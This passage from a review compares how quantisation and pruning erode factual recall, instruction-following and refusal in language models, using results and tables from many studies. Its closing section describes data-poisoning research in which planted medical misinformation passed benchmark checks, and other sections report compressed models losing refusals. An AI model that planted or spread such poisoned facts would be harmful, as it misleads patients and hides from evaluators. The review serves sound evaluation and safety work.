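and applying the same formula again recovers a and b. Rounding 7.0 and 0.4 directly gives 7 and 0. Mixing them first gives about 5.23 and 4.67, which round to 5.23 and 4.49, and unmixing those gives 6.87 and 0.53. The small number survives, with some error. Real models mix thousands of numbers at once, using a grid of plus and minus ones called a Hadamard matrix. After a full rotation, the largest activation was under four times the typical size, and only about a fifth of the values rounded to zero.

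### Lost answers and perplexity

Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested four base models with about 2 to 4 billion weights. They rotated the activations and rounded them to four bits, left the weights alone, and chose the clipping ratio that gave the lowest perplexity. Without access to documents, the models then answered 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and 1,000 from NQ-Open, a set of real search queries. Exact-match scoring can penalize wordy answers, as it did with the medical model, but here each prompt included five worked examples showing the expected form.

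Qwen3-4B appears twice in the table because one of its inputs had a width that the standard software couldn't rotate in one piece. Scores are in percent, with relative changes in brackets.

| Model | Perplexity | TriviaQA | NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 7.81 → 8.36 (+7%) | 56.2 → 50.3 (−10%) | 21.5 → 18.2 (−15%) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 9.39 → 10.86 (+16%) | 35.5 → 29.6 (−17%) | 14.4 → 11.3 (−22%) |
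| Gemma-2-2B | 8.73 → 9.27 (+6%) | 53.4 → 45.9 (−14%) | 18.0 → 16.0 (−11%) |
| Qwen3-4B, rotated in blocks | 7.90 → 10.29 (+30%) | 47.3 → 34.9 (−26%) | 22.4 → 14.1 (−37%) |
| Qwen3-4B, fully rotated | 7.90 → 8.67 (+10%) | 47.3 → 41.1 (−13%) | 22.4 → 17.3 (−23%) |

The paper's headline results are a 6–16% rise in perplexity and a 10–23% fall in accuracy. These ranges exclude the version of Qwen3-4B rotated in blocks, which did much worse.

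Perplexity was still a good guide to which settings did more damage. Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tried other clipping ratios, random rounding, and six-bit activations without rotation. In 33 of 34 comparisons between two settings of the same model, the setting with higher perplexity also lost more factual accuracy.

Two versions of a model can have similar perplexity but lose very different amounts of factual recall. Qwen3-1.7B with six-bit activations and no rotation had a perplexity of 14.98 and lost 23.0 points on TriviaQA. With four-bit activations and rotation, it had a perplexity of 14.19 and lost only 11.7 points. This comparison is more informative than comparing percentage changes in perplexity and accuracy, which are measured on different scales. The other three models showed no clear gap of this kind.

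As with pruning, the models did better when a short passage in the prompt contained the answer. Scores on CoQA, which tests this, fell by at most 6%. Scores on questions about long documents fell by 8–15%, so supplying the text in the prompt did not reliably preserve accuracy.

Multiple-choice scores fell too. On MMLU, Llama, Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma lost 9%, 14% and 12% of their margin above chance, only slightly less than they lost on TriviaQA. A developer who ran MMLU would have noticed this damage, unlike the damage to the medical model. But the block-rotated Qwen3-4B lost 13% on MMLU, half of what it lost on TriviaQA.

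### Which facts the models lost

At its best four-bit setting, each model got 139–164 of the 2,000 questions it had originally answered correctly wrong, and got 44–58 that it had originally missed right. If rounding had only reshuffled the answers, the two numbers would have been closer. (A later section covers the statistics for paired question sets like this.) Different settings of the same model also tended to lose the same correct answers, with up to 2.6 times the overlap expected by chance.

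Sathyanarayanan and Xu estimated how widely known each fact was by counting how many of the other three models could answer the question before rounding. In three of the four models, rounding removed 43–51% of the correct answers that no other model gave, but only 6–9% of those that all the others gave. Qwen3-1.7B, which had the fewest correct answers before rounding, lost 43% and 19% respectively.

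Rounding removed rare answers more often than common ones even when the original models were similarly confident in both, so initial uncertainty doesn't fully explain the difference. The researchers measured how much probability each original model gave to the correct answer and compared only questions with similar confidence. Among these, rounding removed 38–56% of the answers that no other model knew, against 9–12% of those that all the others knew. In a regression that included confidence, each additional model that knew an answer multiplied the odds of losing it by 0.46. An answer known to all three other models therefore had about a tenth the odds of being lost as one known to none.

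Wu, Semenova and colleagues (2026), in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression*, reached a different conclusion about rare facts. They applied 11 quantisation and pruning methods to three assistants with 8 or 9 billion weights, and sorted facts by popularity using Wikipedia page views and similar measures. Mild compression, including four-bit quantisation of the weights, preserved similar shares of the original accuracy on popular, middling and rare facts. Stronger compression often preserved a smaller share on popular facts than on rare ones.

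Both results can be true because Wu and colleagues divided accuracy after compression by accuracy before it, and that ratio counts newly correct answers as well as lost ones. Suppose a model originally answers 100 of 1,000 rare questions and 500 of 1,000 popular ones correctly. If it loses 40 of the rare answers after rounding and gains 30, it keeps 90% of its rare-fact score. If it loses 75 popular answers and gains 20, it keeps 89% of its popular-fact score. The popular facts fare slightly worse by this ratio, even though the model lost 40% of its correct rare answers and only 15% of its correct popular ones. Page views are also a different measure from the number of models that know a fact.

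Wu and colleagues also found that the compressed models often gave their new wrong answers with moderate to high confidence, measured by the probability they assigned to the words. Low confidence would therefore not reliably warn users of a lost fact.

### Random noise of the same size

Sathyanarayanan and Xu also tested whether the loss of rare facts is specific to rounding or would follow from any disturbance. They replaced the rounding error with random noise of the same overall strength. On Llama-3.2-3B without clipping, rounding removed 227 of the 777 answers that the original model got right. The noise removed 506, although perplexity was almost the same (8.84 with rounding and 8.94 with noise). Like rounding, the noise mostly removed answers that few other models got right.

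A second control kept the size of every error and randomized only its sign. This version lost 242 answers, close to the 227 lost to rounding. The damage therefore seems to depend on how large the errors are and where they fall, not on their sign. The differences were much smaller on Qwen3-1.7B, which lost 211 answers to rounding, 247 to noise and 226 to errors with random signs.

These results make it likely that rare facts are simply the easiest to disturb. They also show most clearly that perplexity can be a poor measure of the size of a loss, since two versions of Llama with nearly equal perplexity differed by 279 lost answers. But nobody would deploy a model with random noise added, and the real quantisers in the study differed less in lost answers at similar perplexity.

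The direction of the rounding error does matter when the activations haven't been rotated. In a separate experiment, rounding the activations at a single point in each model to three bits almost entirely removed the models' ability to copy a repeated sequence from the prompt. Noise of the same size left 68% of that ability intact. Without rotation, rounding sets many small values to zero together, which deletes part of the signal instead of blurring it.

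Noise can also stop a model from learning rare facts. Lu and Zhang (2026), in *What the Loss Curve Misses*, trained very small models on invented biographies, simulating four-bit arithmetic throughout. When they mixed the biographies into web text, the four-bit models needed 1.52 times as many repetitions to learn a fact as sixteen-bit models. Yet their average prediction error on held-out text, which determines perplexity, was only about 2% higher. When the researchers tested both sets of models at sixteen bits, the models trained at four bits still needed 1.30 times as many repetitions, so rounding at test time accounts for less than half of the difference.

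### The rotation that halved one model's loss

Qwen3-4B's largest losses came from a software limitation. The input to the last step of the model's feed-forward network has 9,728 numbers, and the standard rotation code has no Hadamard matrix of that size. Sathyanarayanan and Xu first worked around this by rotating the numbers in 19 separate blocks of 512. Each extreme value then spread only within its own block, and the largest activation was still about seven times the typical size.

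They then built a matrix for the full width by combining two smaller ones, of sizes 76 and 128 (76 × 128 = 9,728). Averaged over three random versions of the rotation, the TriviaQA loss fell from 11.2 points to 6.0, and the NQ-Open loss from 7.2 to 5.6. The full rotation took about as long as the blocks when the model processed at least 256 tokens at once, but it was slower for a single token, at 0.091 milliseconds compared with 0.059.

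Ten of the 42 popular open models the researchers checked have at least one input with this problem, but the fix won't help all of them equally. It reduced the TriviaQA loss on Qwen2.5-7B from 3.8 points to 1.8, but made no clear difference on Qwen2.5-0.5B, where the blocks had already removed most of the extreme values. A developer can check for these values before running any benchmark. On Qwen3-4B, measuring perplexity would also have revealed the problem, since perplexity fell from 10.29 to 8.67 with the full rotation.

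### Smaller losses from rounding weights

Wang and colleagues measured recall in assistant versions of Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 after rounding only the weights. The models completed 9,696 short statements about facts such as a country's capital or a company's chief executive. They rounded the weights with three common methods, bitsandbytes, GPTQ and AWQ, which differ in how they limit the rounding error. The table gives the percentage of facts recalled.

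| Version | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 63.25 | 73.08 | 77.62 |
| 8 bits, bitsandbytes | 63.01 | 73.06 | 76.95 |
| 8 bits, GPTQ | 63.22 | 73.03 | 71.39 (see below) |
| 4 bits, bitsandbytes | 60.72 | 70.33 | 72.19 |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 60.10 | 25.20 | not given |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 60.60 | 70.61 | 71.83 |

The Qwen models lost almost nothing at eight bits. The larger loss reported for Llama GPTQ at eight bits is probably a mislabelled four-bit result. The paper's list of models includes only a four-bit GPTQ version of Llama, and the score is close to the other four-bit scores.

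Wang and colleagues describe the losses as modest and conclude that none was severe enough to rule out quantisation. Most of their results support this, but Qwen2.5-14B lost almost two-thirds of its correct answers under four-bit GPTQ. It still named 79% of capitals, but its score on chief executives fell from 58% to 2% and on people's mothers from 59% to 1%. The same model lost less than three points under the other two four-bit methods, so a faulty file is a plausible cause, although the paper does not investigate it. Wang and colleagues also report that smaller models in a family lose more, but the two Qwen sizes lost about the same when the 14B model's GPTQ result is excluded.

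An average can hide which facts a model lost. At four bits, Qwen2.5-7B named every capital correctly with every method tested, but its score fell from 39% to 32–34% on people's mothers and from 49% to 39–46% on chief executives. Scores tended to fall most on the kinds of fact that were already recalled less reliably, which agrees with the results on rare facts.

Rounding raised some scores. AWQ improved Qwen2.5-7B's recall of currencies from 93% to 97%, but a change that small could be chance. The larger gains came on a second test of two-step questions, such as who the mother of the singer of "Superstition" is. Llama 3 answered 4.45% of these correctly before GPTQ rounding and 20.94% after. Wang and colleagues suggest that rounding noise may sometimes help a model recall facts, but a fivefold gain seems too large for that. The original model scored poorly even on the single facts needed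 for the first step, and the rounded files came from a different publisher, so a difference in setup is at least as likely an explanation.

### Neurons that contributed less

To look for the source of the losses, Wang and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it raised the log-probability of the correct answer. They used the lowest score among the top 300 feed-forward neurons in the original model as a threshold, then counted how many neurons in the rounded model reached it.

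The count fell after quantisation, most in the last layers. Total contributions per layer fell most in the final two layers of Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama 3, they fell in the middle and later layers but rose in the last few. Wang and colleagues conclude that quantisation damages decisive information in the late layers.

The evidence for this is indirect. The analysis covered four kinds of fact that had already shown a clear drop in accuracy. When a model gives the correct answer less probability, the neurons that support that answer will usually have lower scores, regardless of where the damage began. An error in an early layer could also weaken what later neurons contribute. A stronger test would restore the original activations in selected neurons and check whether the correct answer returned.

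Sathyanarayanan and Xu ran a test of that kind on a different ability, looking up a value listed in the prompt. In three models, restoring 30 attention heads (small units within the attention layers) to their original values recovered 59–74% of the loss in this ability. They did not repeat the test for recall of facts stored in the weights.

### Recall compared with reasoning

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Stratified Knowledge Scaling Laws for Post-Training Quantized Large Language Models*, asked which abilities depend most on precision. They rounded the weights of Qwen3 and Llama 3 models in 293 configurations, all with GPTQ, and fitted this formula separately to tests of recall, application of knowledge, and reasoning:

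−ln(adjusted accuracy) = K × Nᵃ × (log₂ B)ᵇ × (log₂ C)ᶜ × Gᵈ

N is the number of weights, B is the number of bits, C is the number of sample texts that GPTQ uses to limit its errors, and G is the number of weights that share a step. K and the exponents come from the fit. Adjusted accuracy corrects for guessing. A more negative b means an ability depends more on precision.

In Qwen3, the exponent b was −0.96 for recall and −1.36 for reasoning, so going from four bits to three would raise the left-hand side by about 25% for recall and 37% for reasoning. Zhou and colleagues suggest that reasoning depends more on precision because rounding errors build up over the steps of an argument. In Llama 3 the two exponents were almost equal, at −1.60 and −1.65, so the evidence that reasoning depends most on precision comes mainly from Qwen3.

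A model can lose a larger share of its correct answers on a task with a smaller exponent. Suppose a Qwen3 model has an adjusted accuracy of 30% on recall and 60% on reasoning at four bits. Going to three bits would lower recall to about 22% and reasoning to about 50%. The model would lose 26% of its recall score but 17% of its reasoning score, because recall started lower.

The order also changed at two bits. In models with at least 4 billion weights, reasoning collapsed whatever the settings, but recall partly survived if each step covered a small group of weights and GPTQ had enough sample text. The recall tests required open answers, while four of the five reasoning tests were multiple choice, so the format may explain some of the difference between the two abilities. Zhou and colleagues did not test instruction-following or refusal.

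### Why the estimates differ

Much of the gap between 3–8% and 10–23% arises because Wang and colleagues did not round the activations. When Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded both the weights and the activations to four bits, Llama-3.2-3B's TriviaQA loss more than doubled, from 5.9 points to 13.3, while its perplexity rose only from 8.36 to 8.74. The extra loss was under two points in Gemma and less than one in the block-rotated Qwen3-4B.

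The models and questions differed too. Sathyanarayanan and Xu used smaller models and general trivia. Wang and colleagues used statements that included many facts the models recalled almost perfectly, such as capitals and the languages of countries. Both Qwen models also scored zero on presidents' birth and election years before rounding, so rounding could not lower their scores on those questions.

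Even two bits can be enough for some parts of a model. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) studied recent models that look up short word sequences in very large tables of learned numbers. Emptying the table in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cut its PopQA score from 44.2 to 20.9, so the table helps with factual recall. Storing the table at two bits, with the rest of the model at its original precision, lowered the score only to 43.7 with the team's own method and 43.1 with plain rounding. None of their 40 tests measured instruction following or refusal, so the results don't show whether compliance held as well.

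### Using a word without knowing what it means

In this research, an experiment on rare words comes closest to a compliance test. Singh, Dadwhal and Vedak (2026), in *Saying, Not Knowing*, tested 27 downloadable models at several levels of rounding, using 429 words such as "dirge" and "recondite". One task was to write three sentences that included the word, and the other was to define it in one sentence. The first task resembles IFEval's keyword instructions, and the second is close to open recall, although a definition isn't quite the same as a fact about the world.

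When Granite-4.0-H-1B was rounded to about 2.6 bits per weight, the share of its replies that included the required word fell from 91% to 89%, while the share of its definitions that were correct fell from 84% to 48%. The original model described a dirge as a mournful song. The rounded model denied that "dirge" was a recognized English word, yet wrote "We decided to take a dirge through Europe", which would pass a keyword check.

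The loss was greater for rare words than for common ones in all eight models with fewer than 2 billion weights, and the difference was clear in six. Most models with 3 billion weights or more kept at least 85% of their correct definitions even at 2.6 bits. The standard four-bit files showed no significant loss in any model with at least 1 billion weights.

Perplexity was again a poor measure of the damage. It rose by 48% in Granite-4.0-H-1B, which lost 44% of its correct definitions, and by 45% in Qwen2.5-7B, which lost only 4%.

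Granite passed the keyword check, but that is not enough to establish compliance, so its result does not clearly count as silent loss. Singh and colleagues scored only whether the word appeared, not whether the model wrote exactly three sentences or obeyed the instruction not to define the word. They also ran no refusal test, although quantisation can affect refusals, as the next section describes.

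## Models in which instruction-following fails first

When Salim and colleagues pruned a Llama assistant, instruction-following collapsed before knowledge did. *UniComp* reports that knowledge survives compression better than any other ability it measured. If this were generally true, a damaged assistant would usually fail its compliance tests before it lost many facts. But both studies measured knowledge with multiple-choice tests, on which a model earns points by guessing. Correcting the scores for guessing removes much of the difference and reverses the order in several models.

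### Pruning a Llama assistant by 10 to 70%

Salim and colleagues removed whole attention heads and feed-forward neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. To choose them, they ran the model on a small sample of text and estimated how much its prediction error would change if each weight became zero:

importance = |g × w|

Here w is the weight and g is its gradient, the rate at which the error changes as the weight changes. The researchers added up the scores of all the weights in each head or neuron, then removed the lowest-scoring heads and neurons from each layer. They did not retrain the model in this experiment.

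After a 30% cut, the model's IFEval score had fallen from 0.74 to 0.41, and it could rarely produce data in a required format. Its average on nine tests of knowledge and reasoning fell much more gradually and was still more than half its original value after a 50% cut, while its ability to predict ordinary text lasted longest.

All nine knowledge and reasoning tests are multiple-choice. They include MMLU, TruthfulQA and several tests of common sense, such as picking the most likely continuation of a passage. The study included no tests of open recall or refusal.

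Keeping half the original score is easy on multiple-choice tests like these. Two of the nine have two options per question, and most of the rest have four. Blind guessing would average about 31%, excluding TruthfulQA, whose chance level depends on how it is scored. A model that started at 62% could therefore lose all the knowledge being tested and still keep half its score. A model this damaged would probably score lower on IFEval, but not zero, since Martra's most heavily pruned models still passed about 14% of its prompts.

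A second experiment by Salim and colleagues gives enough detail to correct for guessing. They repeated the pruning with three kinds of sample text: books, maths problems from the GSM8K training set, and a mixture. They don't name the model in the full results, but it appears to be the 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 assistant. The table gives percentage scores after a 30% cut. ARC is a set of multiple-choice school science questions.

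| Sample text | IFEval | MMLU and ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned model | 76.4 | 54.5 | 72.3 |
| Books | 53.2 | 36.8 | 4.2 |
| Maths problems | 54.6 | 39.9 | 50.6 |
| Mixture | 53.2 | 39.2 | 42.2 |

The pruned models kept 70–71% of their IFEval score and 68–73% of their MMLU and ARC scores, so even the raw scores don't show clearly which ability failed first. Guessing would score 25% on MMLU and ARC, and the pruned models kept only 40–51% of their margin above that. Instruction-following therefore held up better than knowledge in this model. This would be true even if broken replies earned 20 points on IFEval by accident, because the models would still have kept about 60% of their score above those 20 points.

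Maths could fail before either instruction-following or factual recall. When book text guided the pruning, a 10% cut lowered the GSM8K score from 72.3% to 18.7%, while IFEval fell only to 70.2%. When maths problems guided it, the same cut left GSM8K at 70.8%. Which ability fails first therefore depends partly on the text a developer uses to choose what to remove.

Salim and colleagues also argue that much of the apparent loss of ability comes from models that no longer answer coherently. They counted a reply as degenerate if it was repetitive enough to compress to under 30% of its original size, or if one three-word sequence filled more than half of it. In models pruned by half, 27% of all replies to GSM8K were degenerate, up from 0.3%, but these made up only 30% of the failures. The remaining failures were coherent replies with wrong answers.

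On IFEval, between 50% and 70% of replies were degenerate after the same cut. The detector overcounts on this benchmark. It also flagged 9% of the unpruned model's replies, probably because lists and structured data compress well. Even so, anyone who read a few dozen replies from such a model would notice the damage without a benchmark.

### What UniComp counts as knowledge

*UniComp* tested seven ways of compressing an assistant, mainly on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Its knowledge score is the average share of the original accuracy that a compressed model keeps on six multiple-choice tests, three of which measure common sense rather than facts. Its instruction-following score comes from 300 IFBench prompts.

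The table compares the published knowledge score with scores on MMLU alone (corrected for guessing) and IFBench. Each figure is a percentage of the original model's score. The Wanda and SparseGPT models had half their weights removed. The other three are smaller models made by distillation, which trains a model to match a larger one's predictions.

| Compressed model | Knowledge score | MMLU above chance | IFBench |
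|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Wanda | 84 | 43 | 73 |
| Llama, SparseGPT | 86 | 64 | 88 |
| Llama, Minitron-Depth | 92 | 99 | 49 |
| Llama, Minitron-Width | 95 | 91 | 45 |
| Qwen, Wanda | 90 | 90 | 84 |
| Qwen, SparseGPT | 93 | 89 | 69 |
| Qwen, Low-Rank Clone | 92 | 85 | 91 |

The two Minitron models fit the paper's conclusion well. They kept nearly all their recognition of facts but lost at least half their IFBench score. The two Qwen models pruned by half also lost more on IFBench than on MMLU. The pruned Llama models and all four models pruned in the regular two-of-every-four pattern lost more on MMLU. In total, six of the eight pruned models lost a larger share of their MMLU margin than of their IFBench score.

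The IFBench figures are also imprecise because they come from only 300 prompts. The original Llama passed 28.3% of them (95% confidence interval 23.5–33.7%), and the Wanda version passed 20.7% (16.5–25.6%). The MMLU intervals extend less than one percentage point on either side of the score.

*UniComp* includes a test closer to open recall in its section on truthfulness. It uses 100 questions each from HotpotQA and SQuAD2 to test for misinformation from a model's internal knowledge. The Llama model pruned with Wanda lost more than half its score on both, falling from 40 to 18 on HotpotQA and from 31 to 15 on SQuAD2. The paper does not say whether the prompts included the supporting passages, so these may be tests of reading rather than recall. Either way, the scores for written answers fell much more than one would expect from the knowledge score of 84, as they did when Wen and colleagues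 compared the two formats directly.

Another result in the paper seems to support its conclusion but is hard to interpret. When pruning was confined to one part of Llama, such as its attention weights or the first half of its layers, and removed under 10% of all the weights, Llama kept 93–97% of its knowledge score but only 27–40% of its IFBench score. Yet it kept 73–88% of its IFBench score when the same kind of pruning removed half the weights across the whole model. The paper doesn't explain why the smaller cut did more harm.

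Like Salim and colleagues, *UniComp* found that the choice of sample text affects how well a pruned model performs. When SparseGPT used maths and science problems instead of web text to guide the pruning of Llama, the model's GSM8K score rose from 37% to 55% and its MMLU score from 48% to 57%. The paper suggests that developers have tuned compression methods to do well on tests like MMLU, which would make knowledge appear to survive compression better than other abilities. It does not report how the new sample text affected IFBench scores.

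### Refusal and answer quality under quantisation

Refusal can fail separately from both knowledge and instruction-following. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of model and number format, using six models with up to about 7 billion weights. Kadadekar scored quality by the replies' coherence and similarity to reference texts. A separate set of tests included refusal of harmful requests from AdvBench.

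In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least ten points. Llama-3.2-1B in four-bit GPTQ format scored 8.5 points higher than the original for similarity to the references, but its refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 68 points. The AWQ version's refusal rate fell by 62 points. A developer who tested refusals only if a quality check found a problem would probably have approved both versions.

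Using four bits doesn't by itself explain these losses. Seven of the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions were among the nine, but a common four-bit format from the llama.cpp software changed refusal rates by less than three points in all six models, as graded by a language model. The size of a loss also depends on how refusals are counted. By the grader's count, refusal rates changed by at most 57 points in AWQ versions and 51 in GPTQ versions, so the 68-point fall partly reflects the counting method. For one version of Mistral-7B, the grader's refusal rate differed by 65 points from a rate based on matching stock phrases.

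Claude Sonnet 4, used as a second grader, relabelled 11,470 replies. Its labels matched the first grader's on 90% of them, and all nine cases still held. Kadadekar ran no instruction-following or open-recall test. These models' replies still read well but fail a compliance test, which is the reverse of silent loss.

In *Jagged Robustness*, Agnihotri, Xu and Vath (2026) included an instruction-following test. They rounded the weights of Qwen3-4B in three ways and gave each version 300 prompts from each of four sets, and a language model graded the replies. The table gives percentages for the original model, the simplest four-bit version (INT4) and AWQ.

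| Test | Original | INT4 | AWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions followed (InFoBench) | 83.3 | 82.3 | 77.7 |
| Ordinary requests answered successfully (WildChat) | 66.0 | 57.7 | 62.3 |
| Deceptive requests fulfilled (DeceptionBench) | 42.7 | 53.7 | 45.3 |
| Unsafe requests fulfilled (SORRY-Bench) | 14.7 | 19.0 | 11.0 |

The INT4 model followed explicit instructions almost as often as before, but it went along with deceptive requests 11 points more often and did worse on ordinary requests. The AWQ model followed instructions less well and fulfilled fewer unsafe requests. Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that these behaviors degrade independently. With 300 prompts, only the rise in deception is clearly larger than sampling error would explain. The decline on ordinary requests is borderline, and the changes in how often the models fulfilled unsafe requests could be due to chance.

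This study's knowledge tests had models rank answer options. The INT4 model's MMLU score fell from 71.6% to 67.3%, losing 9% of its margin above chance, while the number of instructions it followed fell by 1% in relative terms. This weakly suggests that recognition of facts can decline before instruction-following under quantisation, at least on these tests. Neither this study nor Kadadekar's asked a model to recall facts without options, so neither can show loss of recall in models that still pass compliance tests.

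Rounding did much more damage to the 1.7-billion-weight Qwen3. In the INT4 version, the share of unsafe requests that the grader counted as fulfilled rose from 57% to 78%, but the share of incoherent replies rose from 3% to 42%. When asked for the meanest possible insult, the model kept repeating itself about "insinuating". Some of the apparent loss of refusal was probably a loss of coherence, and incoherent replies don't help anyone do harm. The model's scores on option-ranking tests, which Agnihotri and colleagues describe as more consistent, fell by at most about five points. But on GPQA, a hard four-option science test, its score fell from 31.0% to 25.9%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

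### Four small models with layers removed

Dhoka and colleagues come closest to testing the order of failure directly, because they ran IFEval, XSTest and MMLU on the same pruned assistants, along with tests of maths, function calling (writing correct commands for other software) and structured output. They removed whole layers, choosing those that changed their input least:

influence = 1 − cosine similarity(input, output)

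The researchers removed the layers with the least influence first. A layer's influence is near zero when its output points in almost the same direction as its input. Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B each lost two of their 16 layers, SmolLM2-1.7B lost four of 24 and Qwen2.5-1.5B lost seven of 28. The researchers chose the cuts to leave each model damaged but still measurable, so the amounts of damage aren't comparable between models.

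Function calling and maths collapsed in all four models, keeping at most 7% of their original scores. On raw scores, instruction-following also failed before knowledge and refusal in every model. But after correcting for chance (25% on MMLU and 50% on the balanced refusal score), instruction-following was on average the least damaged of the six abilities. It kept a larger share of its original score than knowledge did in Llama (43% against 0%) and OLMo (66% against 9%), and a smaller share in Qwen (20% against 24%) and SmolLM2 (33% against 68%).

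This correction has a weakness too, because Llama scored only 32% on MMLU before pruning and OLMo only 36%. On 300 questions, sampling error alone can shift a score by about five points either way, which is most of Llama's margin above chance and about half of OLMo's. Qwen, at 58%, is the only one of the four with much knowledge to lose on this test.

### Repairing the models

Developers usually retrain a pruned model briefly to repair it. Dhoka and colleagues built their repair data from six sets of prompts: instructions with checkable constraints, harmful and harmless requests, maths problems, function calls, structured-output tasks and general requests. The unpruned version of each model wrote the replies, and for most skills the researchers kept only replies that succeeded, such as instruction-following replies that passed an IFEval check. They then added low-rank weights to each pruned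 model and trained those weights on equal amounts of data from the six sets.

The table shows each model's scores as a percentage of the original model's, after pruning and after repair on 4.48 million tokens. The repaired scores are averages over three training runs. The last column gives the share of harmless XSTest prompts that the repaired model refused.

| Model | IFEval | Balanced refusal score | MMLU | Harmless prompts refused |
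|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43 → 70 | 75 → 102 | 76 → 115 | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20 → 59 | 80 → 100 | 57 → 67 | 52% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 33 → 77 | 77 → 97 | 87 → 94 | 23% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 66 → 73 | 85 → 98 | 72 → 80 | 16% |

Refusal came back almost fully in every model, while instruction-following stayed 23–41% below its original level. Llama's MMLU score reached 115% of the unpruned model's, but this was a rise from about 32% to 37%, which could be chance. Qwen's margin above random guessing recovered from 24% to about 42% of its original size, SmolLM2's from 68% to about 86%, and OLMo's from 9% to about 35%.

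Dhoka and colleagues also repaired each model on only 1 million tokens. As a percentage of the original model's score, MMLU was within two points of its level after 4.48 million tokens, so the extra training made little difference to knowledge. Maths gained most from the extra tokens, rising from 38% to 58% of its original score in Llama. Instruction-following gained seven points in SmolLM2 and three or fewer in the other models.

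Qwen's refusal score of 100% means that repair restored the original model's behavior, including its main fault, which was refusing harmless prompts. The unpruned model refused 97% of unsafe prompts and 51% of harmless ones. It also wrote the repair data, and after training on that data, the pruned model refused 52% of harmless prompts.

The balanced score can also barely change when behavior changes a lot. In another run, the researchers used short trial repairs to decide how much of each kind of data to include, and their method gave Qwen no refusal examples. The resulting model refused 50% of unsafe prompts and 6% of harmless ones. Its balanced score was (0.50 + 0.94) / 2 = 0.72, against 0.73 for the original. A developer who tracked only that average would have missed that the model lost almost half its refusals of unsafe prompts. Dhoka and colleagues recommend reporting the two rates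 separately.

### Repair with ordinary text

Repair data need not contain instructions. Sengupta, Chaudhary and Chakraborty (2025), in *Pruning Laws for Large Language Models*, repaired pruned models with a small sample of Wikipedia text and measured how the repair changed the rate at which different abilities decline. They pruned ten models with 1.3 to 30 billion weights by 10 to 90% and fitted the results to

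score after = score before × P₀ × (1 − r)^α

where r is the share of the model removed. The exponent α sets how steeply scores fall, and P₀ adjusts the starting level.

| Type of test | α before repair | α after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 2.42 | 2.39 |
| Language modelling | 0.73 | 0.47 |
| Reasoning | 0.22 | 0.24 |

Repair greatly reduced the decline in language modelling but barely changed the decline in question answering. With the fitted values of P₀, a model pruned by 30% keeps about 59% of its language-modelling score before repair and 73% after. It keeps about 61% of its question-answering score before repair and 56% after, a difference too small to mean much given the uncertainty in the fits.

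Sengupta and colleagues infer from this that repair restores general language patterns but does poorly at restoring knowledge retrieval. Their evidence for the second part is indirect, because their question-answering test, CoQA, supplies the answer in a passage and so doesn't test open recall. The gain in language modelling also comes partly from training on similar text, since they took the repair text from WikiText-2, which they also used for one of the two language-modelling tests.

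The low exponent for reasoning also reflects the format of the tests. All five are multiple-choice, so guessing raises the scores of even the most heavily pruned models. When the team pruned GPT-OSS-20B, a newer model, α was 3.53 on CoQA and only 0.52 on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. The team ran no compliance tests, so the results don't show whether instruction-following would have recovered faster than question answering.

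### Whether repair can hide lost facts

Repairing a model that has stopped following instructions could in principle leave it able to pass compliance tests but still missing facts. A few thousand examples can teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests again, because the same few behaviors apply to almost any prompt. Facts don't generalize in this way, so examples that never mention the discovery of the Azores can help the model produce the date only if it still has that date stored.

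Salim and colleagues saw signs in their smaller model that training after pruning can improve compliance without improving recognition of facts. They used maths problems to guide the pruning, then trained the pruned model on 1.5 million tokens of general instructions to match the predictions of a larger model, Gemma 3 12B. In the version with 40% of its prunable parts removed, IFEval rose from 37.7% to 47.4% while MMLU and ARC stayed at about 34%. In the version with half removed, IFEval rose from 30.9% to 40.3% while MMLU and ARC fell slightly, from 29.5% to 28.8%. When book text had guided the pruning, the same training did not improve IFEval at either level. Each result comes from a single training run.

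None of the repaired models lost factual recall while passing both compliance tests. That model scored 47.4% on IFEval after repair, compared with 76.4% originally, so anyone who ran the test would still have noticed a problem. The four models repaired by Dhoka and colleagues also remained well below their original IFEval scores, even though their training data included examples that had passed IFEval's checks.

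A developer who ran only a refusal test would miss the repaired Qwen model's loss of knowledge. The model matched the original on the balanced XSTest score and refused almost the same share of harmless prompts, but its MMLU score was about 39%, down from 58%. Because MMLU is multiple-choice, the drop is evidence of a loss of recognition rather than of open recall.

Lighter cuts seem more likely to produce a fully silent loss, since repair would have less compliance to restore. With only one of its 16 layers removed, and before any repair, Llama-3.2-1B kept at least 75% of its original score on everything except maths. Dhoka and colleagues did not test that version after repair.

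## Models with planted false facts

Someone can also corrupt a model's facts on purpose by putting misinformation in its training text or altering its weights. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of a model's training text with medical misinformation. The model then gave more harmful answers but did about as well as clean models on five medical benchmarks. A single altered fact is even harder to find, because a random set of questions will almost never include it.

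Most researchers in this area have checked for other damage to the model with medical exams or perplexity, not with instruction-following or refusal tests. Their results therefore can't establish that a model loses factual recall while still passing compliance tests.

### Medical misinformation in training text

Alber and colleagues used The Pile, a large public collection of training text. According to TechSpot, a technology news site, they chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. Together, these topics appeared in about 4.5% of the documents. They first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the relevant text in one of these fields with false articles. Models trained on the altered text gave more misinformation on the targeted topics and more harmful content on other medical subjects.

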